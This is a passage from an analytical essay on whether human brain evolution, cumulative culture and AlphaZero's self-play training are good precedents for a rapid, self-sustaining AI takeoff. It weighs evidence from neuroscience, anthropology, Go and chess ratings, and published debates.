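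The record does at least count against the claim that every step up in intelligence needs many times more hardware than the last, since the human brain is not a hundred times larger than that of *Australopithecus*.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count the cells in a whole brain. Her team dissolves the tissue into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stains those that come from neurons, and counts a sample. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex and most of the rest in the cerebellum.

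How many neurons a larger brain has depends on the kind of animal. Rodent species with larger brains have larger, more widely spaced neurons, whereas primate neurons stay densely packed at any brain size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculates that a rodent with a 1.5 kg brain would have 12 billion neurons and a typical primate with a brain that size would have 93 billion. Humans have close to the number expected for a primate with a brain as large as ours, while gorillas and orangutans have roughly 33 billion. Each billion neurons uses about six kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs a little over 500.

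This suggests that much of human ability came from more of the same components rather than a new kind of brain. Yudkowsky also notes that the gross anatomy hardly changed, but he thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning it lies in how neurons process information. He argues that humans would have evolved much sooner if size had been enough, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Cell counts can't settle this, because two brains with the same number of neurons may connect them very differently.

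Scale alone is not enough for human-level intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, although nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. The long-finned pilot whale has around 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice as many as humans have by the same counting method. Brain size also predicts little about intelligence among people. In a 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues, brain volume had a correlation of 0.24 with measured intelligence, which would account for about 6% of the variation.

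For AI, the two explanations support different scenarios. If hominids gained mainly from scale, they are a precedent for AI progress in which companies keep buying hardware and training larger models. If they gained from better wiring, they give more support to a self-sustaining explosion driven by software alone, which by definition happens without hardware growth. The neuron counts are somewhat better evidence for scale than for wiring.

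### Rivals, food and longer lives

Brains may have grown for reasons that have little to do with general problem-solving. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that primates needed larger brains to keep track of larger social groups. Competition within these groups could easily become an arms race, in which each individual gains by being slightly cleverer than its neighbours but the group gains almost nothing. The returns in offspring would then stay high even if the extra intelligence achieved little else.

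The evidence for a purely social explanation is mixed. DeCasien and colleagues (2017) found that diet predicts brain size better than group size does across more than 140 primate species. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) modeled mathematically how brains and bodies grow under different pressures. Their model produced human-sized brains when 60% of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food, 30% required cooperation and 10% came from conflict between groups. Competition between individuals mattered little. If the model is right, most of the growth reflected an ability to deal with the world, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

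Easier access to energy is a different kind of explanation for brain growth, because it makes a brain easier to sustain without making it more useful. Brains can then grow even if the returns to size are falling. Suppose the benefit of each extra gram is inversely proportional to the brain's size. If energy then takes half as much effort to obtain, the best size doubles, although the last gram of the larger brain brings only half as much benefit as the last gram did before.

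Cooking may have made energy easier to obtain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) calculated that a human living on the raw diet of an ape would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. However, clear signs of regular fire use go back only about 400,000 years, and brains had already more than doubled in size by then. Aiello and Wheeler (1995) suggested that a smaller gut had freed energy for the brain, but Navarrete and colleagues (2011) found no such trade-off across 100 species of mammal.

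Longer lives could also have made brains more worthwhile. A post on Econlib discusses an argument by the economist Arthur Robson, who noticed that brain size and lifespan rose together. Hunter-gatherers used so many resources to raise each child that they could not have recovered them if people had died as young as chimpanzees do. A long enough life would make a brain worth the resources it required, even if the brain was no more useful in any single year.

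These explanations weaken the inference from larger brains to better returns on each additional unit of intelligence, but they don't imply that extra intelligence was useless. The brain's share of the energy budget rose, and abundant food alone would not explain why the brain gained more than other organs did.

### What natural selection was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans surpassed chimpanzees abruptly, and attributes this to what evolution was selecting for. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing technology or doing science. A simple change to its brain might have made it much better at both without giving it any more offspring, so selection would not have favoured the change, even if those abilities would matter to its distant descendants. Once such abilities began to help individuals, selection could quickly begin to favour them.

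AI developers, on the other hand, want useful systems from the beginning, and they will adopt any simple change that makes a system more useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. This fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps are more common in features that are not a product's main purpose.

A commenter called Rohin illustrates the point in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with the example of a physicist who, after years of physics, needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity. The physicist learns it far faster than a beginner would. A graph of his skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because he had not tried to learn it before.

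In the essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that developers, like evolution, will probably overlook some simple and powerful changes. He gives only a 30% chance that they will continually pursue all of them. For example, most of the field neglected neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticised early versions in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave the details of a network to the training process, and may train for whatever is easiest to measure while hoping that more general abilities follow. That is a reasonable worry about companies that reward models for answers a computer can check. But Ngo concedes that a half-capable AI is worth building because people can fill its gaps, whereas a half-capable animal has to survive on its own.

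The disagreement comes down to a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys, generation after generation, for progress towards a technological civilisation. Rohin expects the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was, at least if the breeders can reward early signs of intelligence. Ngo leans slightly towards a sudden rise even then, because some abilities may be of little use until others are in place, but he puts very little weight on his own numbers.

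Christiano's reply is a good reason not to infer a sudden jump in AI from the sudden rise of humans, but it is a much weaker argument against a high payoff from intelligence. Even if natural selection produced human abilities by accident, a modest change to an ape's brain was enough to produce them. Engineers who look for such changes on purpose might find more of them, though perhaps one at a time.

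### A single lineage, seen by its descendants

Humans study their own lineage because it is the one that produced scientists, which makes it a selected sample. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,024 lineages start to grow larger brains and that half of the remaining ones stop at each stage. After ten stages, we would expect one to be left. Its members would see ten successes in a row and might conclude that brain growth always helps, although the chance of an eleventh success is still one half.

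The other lineages are therefore part of the evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a puzzle about the human capacity for culture. Researchers of rival schools agree that its benefits are so large that even small first steps should set off a feedback between culture and brain evolution, yet it evolved to this degree only in humans. If the returns are so high, one would expect more species to have developed it this far. Yudkowsky instead takes the lead of a single species as a sign that returns did not diminish. Where they do diminish, he would expect no species to be far ahead, as with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none has a commanding lead. The rarity of this capacity and the size of the human lead both make sense if returns are high only beyond a point that few lineages reach.

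Yudkowsky also considers whether luck could have concealed the difficulty of evolving intelligence, using an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred, almost all of them will fail. The few who succeed will have spent no longer on the hundred-hour locks than on the ten-hour ones, because anyone who needed more time ran out of it. We therefore can't tell from the successful lockpickers' times which locks were hard.

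If the evolution of intelligence had several such steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, hundreds of millions of years apart. One is therefore unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and humans. Such extreme luck may explain why Earth has complex animals at all, but it explains the last tripling of the brain poorly. A run of milder luck, like the ten stages above, is still possible.

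### A payoff without a feedback loop

Yudkowsky finds it implausible that returns to intelligence were high up to the human level and then stopped. They stop there in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, where any mind that reaches human generality can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky objects that some people never manage to understand linear algebra, and that a mind that could build itself new ways of representing a problem would have an obvious advantage over us. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but not that so young a species has already crossed all of them.

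The timing raises another doubt, because most of the visible gap between humans and chimpanzees opened up after brains had stopped growing. Brains had reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Social learning may explain much of the gap. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that an unusual trait of modern humans caused their success. Chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, for example, but an initial surplus of those traits in their ancestors didn't cause the two to diverge.

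Even if the returns to intelligence were very high, hominid evolution would not test the feedback loop. A hominid with a slightly better brain could make a better hand axe, but it could not give its children a better brain than its genes allowed. Brains improved through mutation and selection, and better brains did not speed up either process. There was some feedback, since cleverer rivals made intelligence more important and larger brains made better wiring more valuable. But this feedback acted through genetic change, and even a mutation with a 3% advantage took thousands of years to spread.

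Yudkowsky knows this and adds the feedback loop himself. He takes the curve that natural selection climbed at a steady pace and asks how fast a mind would climb it if its pace depended on its own intelligence. A weak mind would get stuck, but one above some threshold would accelerate. Fossils give some support for the curve, while the loop is an assumption about AI.

AI training also differs from evolution in what it changes. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope calls human evolution a very bad reference class for AI training. Evolution adjusted the genes that set up a learning brain, then discarded nearly everything the brain learned in its lifetime before making the next small adjustment. AI developers adjust the trained network directly and can copy the result.

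The hominid record bears mainly on *b* in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, *a* + *b* × *c* > 1, where *b* is the extra discovery that comes from extra capability. The record suggests that *b* can be large, but it doesn't provide a number.

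## Cumulative culture as a rival explanation

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson attribute much of humanity's success to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve until it exceeds what any individual could invent. On this view, humans overtook other apes mainly because they could learn from one another. As an example of a skill whose details are hard to work out alone, Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how the hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials.

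Yudkowsky attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees mostly to better brains. This partly overlaps with the cultural explanation, since a growing stock of know-how would also have favoured brains that could absorb more of it. But if the gap is mostly due to shared knowledge, it is poor evidence of what a more intelligent mind could achieve by itself.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes at every kind of task, whereas if humans are specialised for learning from others, children should pull ahead on social tasks first. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Each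 participant spent three to five hours on the tasks.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues consider this strong support for the cultural explanation. However, the tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, which had a single trial. Children did clearly better on the other three tests of cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children's real advantage may lie in understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. About two-thirds of the children's lead on social tasks comes from just three trials of learning by watching.

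The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compares toddlers with much more mature animals. Human general intelligence might develop later. The results are good evidence that children have an early talent for learning from others, but weaker evidence that this talent explains what adults can do. Social skill alone is not enough for technology, since dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks.

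### When knowledge starts to accumulate

A simple model shows how a small improvement in learning from others could have large effects. Suppose each generation inherits a stock of knowledge *K*, adds a share *g* through invention and fails to pass on a share *l*. The next generation then inherits

K × (1 + g − l)

Let *g* be 5%. If people fail to pass on 8% of what they know, knowledge shrinks by 3% a generation, and only 22% remains after 50 generations. If they fail to pass on 2%, it grows by 3% a generation and more than quadruples over the same period. Both groups are equally inventive, but only the second is above the threshold, where invention exceeds loss.

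The threshold exists because people in this model invent more when they know more. Suppose instead that each generation invents ten techniques, regardless of how many it already has. The total then settles at 20 if people lose half their techniques every generation, and at 1,000 if they lose 1%. Better transmission makes the total fifty times larger, but growth still eventually stops. So whether the human takeoff was a one-time gain depends on how much old knowledge helps people find new knowledge.

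Henrich adds the size of the group. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do worse, but in a large group someone will probably do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that person. The result is

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how widely copies vary. Skill improves only if *N* is above e^(α/β − 0.577). For a hard skill with an α/β of 8, that is about 1,700 people. For an easier one with an α/β of 6, it is about 230. If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, people gradually lose the hard skill while the easier one keeps improving.

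### What Tasmania may have lost

Henrich designed the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and Europeans later found about 4,000 people there with a toolkit of some 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Kremer used the same separation to test his model of population and technology.

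The Tasmanians' ancestors also seem to have had more technology than their descendants. Seven thousand years ago, people at a site called Rocky Cape left one bone tool for every three stone tools. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to 15, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared. Fish bones had vanished from sites across the island by 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

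Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices instead. Grease may have protected them from the cold better than clothing, and seals may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego faced a similar or harsher climate and still made elaborate tools. He also reports a suggestion that the fish bones came from seals' stomachs, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished.

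*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) questions the model itself. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that people learn mostly from their parents, and if everyone copies only a parent or the majority, group size has no effect on skill. People can also make up for lost skill by practising more. Even if some skill is lost, people may have little reason to abandon a technology, as when a village's nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100.

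Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only some of the time, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. That answers the objection about parents, but *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports another concern, that the result may depend on the probability curve Henrich chose for copying errors.

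The reply left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. A later review, summarised in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, disputes that Tasmanian culture became simpler, because people there made clothes and canoes after they had stopped making bone tools. The case illustrates how a threshold could work, but the evidence is too uncertain to confirm that a threshold operated in Tasmania.

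### Bigger groups, bigger toolkits

Comparisons of many societies depend less on one island's archaeology. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Collard found no such relation in his studies of other societies, and he later co-wrote the critique of the Tasmanian model.

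Henrich and colleagues argue that those other studies counted the wrong people. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may share knowledge with thousands. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody has records of who learned from whom. The correlation among farmers and herders could also arise because better tools feed more people. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, expect population and technology to affect each other in a feedback loop like Kremer's.

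Experiments can control group size. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Planes flew further over the generations only when participants had a single person to copy, and even then the improvement was about the same as for people who practised alone. Larger groups produced some better planes to copy, but the extra examples may have overloaded participants' memories. Henrich and colleagues cite other experiments in which larger groups did accumulate more skill. A larger group probably helps only if learners can recognise and absorb its best ideas.

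### Bees that learn what they could not invent

Some animals besides humans can learn skills from others that are too difficult for them to invent alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found that bumblebees could learn from other bees how to open a two-step puzzle box. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* reports a similar result in apes.

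But researchers had trained the first bees, so the bees did not build up the skill over generations. The primatologist Christophe Boesch sees signs of such a build-up in how wild chimpanzees crack nuts and extract honey. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* cautions that he infers this history from differences between sites, and that any accumulation is minimal compared with that in humans.

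These findings weaken the claim that only humans have the ingredients of cumulative culture. They are compatible with a threshold, because animals below it could still learn a lot from one another.

### Pope's one-time gain

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human takeoff came when culture began to pass on some of the lifetime learning that had previously been lost at death. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Culture that preserved only one ten-thousandth of this learning would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes.

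AI developers have no comparable waste to fix. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each model uses far more computing than the last. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much computing as the newest, so even perfect reuse of that earlier work would gain little.

AI models also start with the benefits of human culture, because they learn from human text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups them with language and Wikipedia as ways of drawing on what other people have learned. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that the step from no science to science can happen only once. We can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent mind could improve those predictions only slightly, though there is much more room to improve predictions of, for example,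 a new drug's effects.

Pope's argument removes a precedent for an intelligence explosion, but he does not rule one out. He thinks that AI systems could still produce a fast takeoff by doing AI research or by gathering their own training data, though he expects a smaller relative jump than the one culture brought.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that understanding why a past jump happened does not make it irrelevant, and that few historical comparisons would be relevant if it did. AI systems also do something quite similar to teaching when they prepare training data for their successors. Human progress sped up again with farming and with modern science, long after people had begun to pass on knowledge. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests that AI could get its own boost once it understands enough to choose what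 to learn and to build new insights on earlier ones.

AI models no longer learn only from human text, but also through reinforcement learning. If this new way of learning explains the steeper trend since 2024, it roughly doubled the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a much smaller jump than the one human culture produced.

### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson interprets human evolution differently. He expects a new growth mode, but not a single AI that far outpaces everyone else. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a new architecture. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he thinks the brain has many different modules, so improving one does little for the whole. For example, if a task needs equal time from each of 100 modules,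 making one infinitely fast speeds up the task by only about 1%.

Hanson also thinks that innovations spread. "Shared AI Wins", an essay from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, argues that AI systems able to share their improvements would beat isolated ones, because a system that made one discovery by itself would still need thousands from everyone else.

Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of large, "lumpy" innovations could change his view of intelligence. The Transformer looks like one, because it accounts for a large share of the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But Google researchers published the design, and competitors built their own models on it. The Transformer is evidence that progress doesn't come through small steps alone, but it also supports Hanson's expectation that even a large innovation will spread.

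### Copying without loss

A person needs years to teach someone else a difficult skill, whereas a company can quickly make exact copies of a trained AI model, each with all the original's skills. In the simple model of culture, *l* falls to zero, so any invention adds to the stock. Some people therefore think AI could cross a further threshold that human culture never reached.

Copying preserves skills but does not improve them. In Henrich's equation, perfect copying means α and β are both zero, so average skill never changes. Improvement requires new ideas and a way to pick out the good ones. Another reader of Pope's post similarly argues that an AI system can learn from its own output only if it can judge results better than it can produce them. This condition is easier to meet for mathematical proofs than for research plans.

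Combining new knowledge may also be harder than copying it. If 1,000 copies of a model each learn something different, the company has 1,000 different models and needs further training or good written notes to combine what they learned. Crossing the threshold guarantees that knowledge accumulates, but not that it accumulates faster and faster.

### Tests of the rival readings

Researchers could repeat the comparison between children and apes with older children who have had little schooling. If the children did far better than the apes on physical tasks without much teaching, general intelligence would look more important and culture less so. Hanson says he would also be influenced by the discovery of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

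Developers could test this in AI by letting successive models pass on notes, code and training data while keeping hardware and human text fixed. If Pope is right, improvement should be gradual and depend on how much useful data each model adds. If there is a second threshold, weak models should soon stop improving, or get worse as errors build up, while slightly stronger ones should keep improving with each generation. Varying how much each model can pass on would show whether transmission limits their improvement.

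Researchers could test Hanson's claim about sharing by comparing companies. The best measure would be how long competitors take to match a new ability, especially when its inventor keeps the method secret. Anthropic is one case to follow, since METR found that its models have been improving almost twice as fast as before. If competitors speed up by a similar amount within a year or so, that would support Hanson, but if Anthropic's lead keeps growing over several generations of models, that would be evidence against him.

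## AlphaZero: superhuman play within hours

In 2017, AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, started with random chess moves and four hours later was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined for years. By comparison, brains and culture took thousands of generations to put humans far ahead of other apes. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so each improvement in its play also improved its training data. People who expect an intelligence explosion often cite AlphaZero because of this feedback loop.

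### How the loop works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability *p* and estimates the game's result as a number *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before training, the network's settings are random, so both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the search explores how the game might continue. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, explored 1,600 continuations per move in about 0.4 seconds. At each branch, the search takes the move with the highest value of

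Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated result after that move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is how often the search has chosen a move in this position, n is how often it chose this one, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A favourite with a probability of 60% and 80 tries has a bonus of 0.07 added to its Q. A move with a probability of 10% and four tries gets 0.20, so the search tries it next unless the favourite's average result is at least 0.13 better.

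The moves that the search visits most are usually much stronger than the network's own first choices. The program plays one of them, searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

where π is the share of visits each move received. The first part is large when the network predicted the wrong result, and the second when it gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. (A further small term keeps the network's settings from growing too large.) The better network then guides the next search, which finds better moves again.

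The loop works because the search gives the network something better than its own play to imitate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured the difference in Elo points, a scale on which a player who is *d* points ahead can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. AlphaGo Zero's fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

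### Match results

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. In the first run, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. In the second run, a larger network played 29 million games over 40 days. It then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

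The hardware below is what each program used to play, not to train. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and GPUs are graphics chips. The rating for Crazy Stone, an older program, comes from a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

| Go program | Known for | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Leading program before AlphaGo | – | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
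| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat professionals online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learned without human games, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaZero used nearly the same algorithm for three games, with a separate network for each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, give these results:

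| Game | Program overtaken during training | Total training | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo, after 2 hours | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours | 13 days | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The chess result is more solid than the one DeepMind first announced. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reported only 100 games against Stockfish, at one minute a move. In the later match, each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish by a wide margin. It won while examining 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

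AlphaZero's short training time is less impressive given how much hardware it used. It generated its practice games on 5,000 TPUs over nine hours, which is equivalent to about five years of computing on a single TPU.

### Why the curves flatten

AlphaZero improved rapidly in its first hours of chess training and slowly after that. It matched Stockfish after 300,000 training steps. After another 400,000, its score in the final match corresponded to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. This comparison is rough, because the ratings during training came from much faster games, and frequent draws between strong players shrink rating differences. There may also have been little room for further improvement, since experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

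But the curve would flatten even without a ceiling. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports experiments in which AlphaZero learned Hex, a simpler board game. It finds that a player with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two-thirds of their games, a lead of 120 Elo points. Progress was smooth. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relation in Connect Four and Pentago.

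A program that trains on a fixed number of chips uses the same amount of computation every hour. By the Hex rule, it would gain 120 points between the first hour and the second, another 120 by the fourth and another 120 by the eighth, with each gain taking twice as long as the last.

Progress would stay steady only if each gain of 120 points doubled the speed of training, and it would accelerate only if each gain more than doubled it. But skill at Hex or chess doesn't speed up training. AlphaZero is therefore an example of real feedback without acceleration, much like the case where AI helps AI research but *a* + *b* × *c* stays below 1.

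### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In October 2017, two months before DeepMind announced AlphaZero, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published the piece. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single laboratory had built it from a few simple parts. Hanson, by contrast, had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from different companies.

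Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows unlimited self-play. He also did not claim that the program improved its own design. He argued that if capability can rise this fast without self-improvement, speed alone is no reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple tool. Computer science already had simple tools that were superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and together they had not produced general intelligence. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He still doubted that one small system could outpace the rest of the world, and he thought the best evidence would be how complex systems with broad and strong abilities turn out to be.

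The versions of AlphaGo give Yudkowsky less support than his argument suggests. AlphaGo Master used essentially the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and human-designed features. It was already 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero added only another 327, so most of the improvement did not come from discarding human knowledge. Surprisingly, though, that knowledge was unnecessary. When Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate human experts, it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

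AlphaZero then showed that the method also worked for games other than Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program that was both general and strong. But each trained network played only one game. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Brundage had already distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from methods for building general systems. AlphaZero was excellent evidence of progress on the first but hardly any evidence of progress on the second.

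Some of the evidence Hanson asked for has since come from large language models, and it is mixed. A single network of fairly uniform design now handles a very wide range of tasks, which counts against the view that breadth requires many separate tools. But these models get much of their ability from human text, so accumulated knowledge mattered far more for them than for AlphaGo Zero.

### Decades of Go and chess programs

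AlphaZero's few hours or days of training followed decades of work on game-playing programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first Go program dates from 1968 and that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They took another 30 years to surpass the best players. In chess, the progress from beginner to superhuman play took about 49 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020).

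The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by testing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that no jump in these ratings from 1984 to 2018 equalled ten years of progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress and came partly from a change of hardware.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so these ratings do not include it. It probably would not have stood out if they did. Programs gained roughly 42 Elo points a year as they crossed the human range, which runs from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the highest rating on record. At that rate, AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish equals a little over a year of progress. AlphaZero learned chess within hours, but it was only slightly ahead of existing programs because they had already improved so much.

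Progress in Go looks much more like a jump. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes AlphaGo as a big leap after gradual improvement, which is consistent with AlphaGo Fan's rating of some 1,200 points above Crazy Stone's.

Brundage argues that this comparison leaves out computing power. On 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. The largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, more than any earlier Go program he knew of. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 (amateur level) to well over 3,000 (professional level). DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on a rival program that was improving quickly.

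The victory also surprised people more than it should have. Some experts had said it was a decade away, but in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Brundage counts this forecast as one year off.

AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Fan but played on four chips instead of 176, so the hardware used during play can't explain the improvement. The growth in training computation could help explain it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing roughly tenfold a year.

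This growth could explain roughly 800 of the 2,000 Elo points between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero. Under the Hex rule, ten times as much training computation adds 400 points, so two years of tenfold annual growth would add 800. Silver and colleagues separately found that two changes to the network's design added about 600 points each, which would cover the rest. The close match may be a coincidence. Nobody has shown that the Hex rule applies to Go, and DeepMind's own computing budget may not have followed the general trend.

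*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) also supports the conclusion that computing explains a large part of the gain. It attributes at least half of the long-run improvement in both chess and Go to computing, including the changes to algorithms needed to use it. After allowing for computing, progress in Go still sped up in 2015–2017, but the leap looks more like the result of a large investment and a few good ideas than a break with earlier progress.

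### A loop that never changed its own method

AlphaZero's play improved, but its search rule, training equation and network design stayed the same throughout training. Human researchers had improved the method, and it took them two years to get from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero. They took the search technique from Go programs of the mid-2000s and the network's residual connections from computer vision. Earlier Go programs had also learned from self-play, but Silver and colleagues note that two of them reached only a weak amateur level.

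An AI system that did this research itself would add an outer loop that improves AlphaZero's design, beyond the inner loop that improves its play. AlphaZero's training curve gives little evidence of how fast the outer loop would run, because it measures only the inner loop while the design stays fixed. The two years of human work are more relevant. Successive versions of AlphaGo gained about 600, 1,100 and 300 points, which is fast progress with no obvious acceleration.

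Go also has two features that most research lacks. The rules identify the winner without error, so the program can't learn to win by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. And practice requires only computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 1,300 years. It learned in little time, but it needed a very large number of games. If AI research requires experiments that take days each, a system that needed millions of them would be impractical, however fast it computed.

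AlphaZero refutes the idea that AI progress must slow down near human level. Its learning curve showed no distinct change at that level, which it passed without training on human games. It is a good precedent for a rapid rise in a field where results can be scored reliably and practice is easy to generate, but a poor one for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Practice with checkable answers

AI companies have since applied part of this method to language models. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. For code, the program runs tests on the code instead. As in AlphaGo Zero, the model learns from attempts that turned out better than its average.

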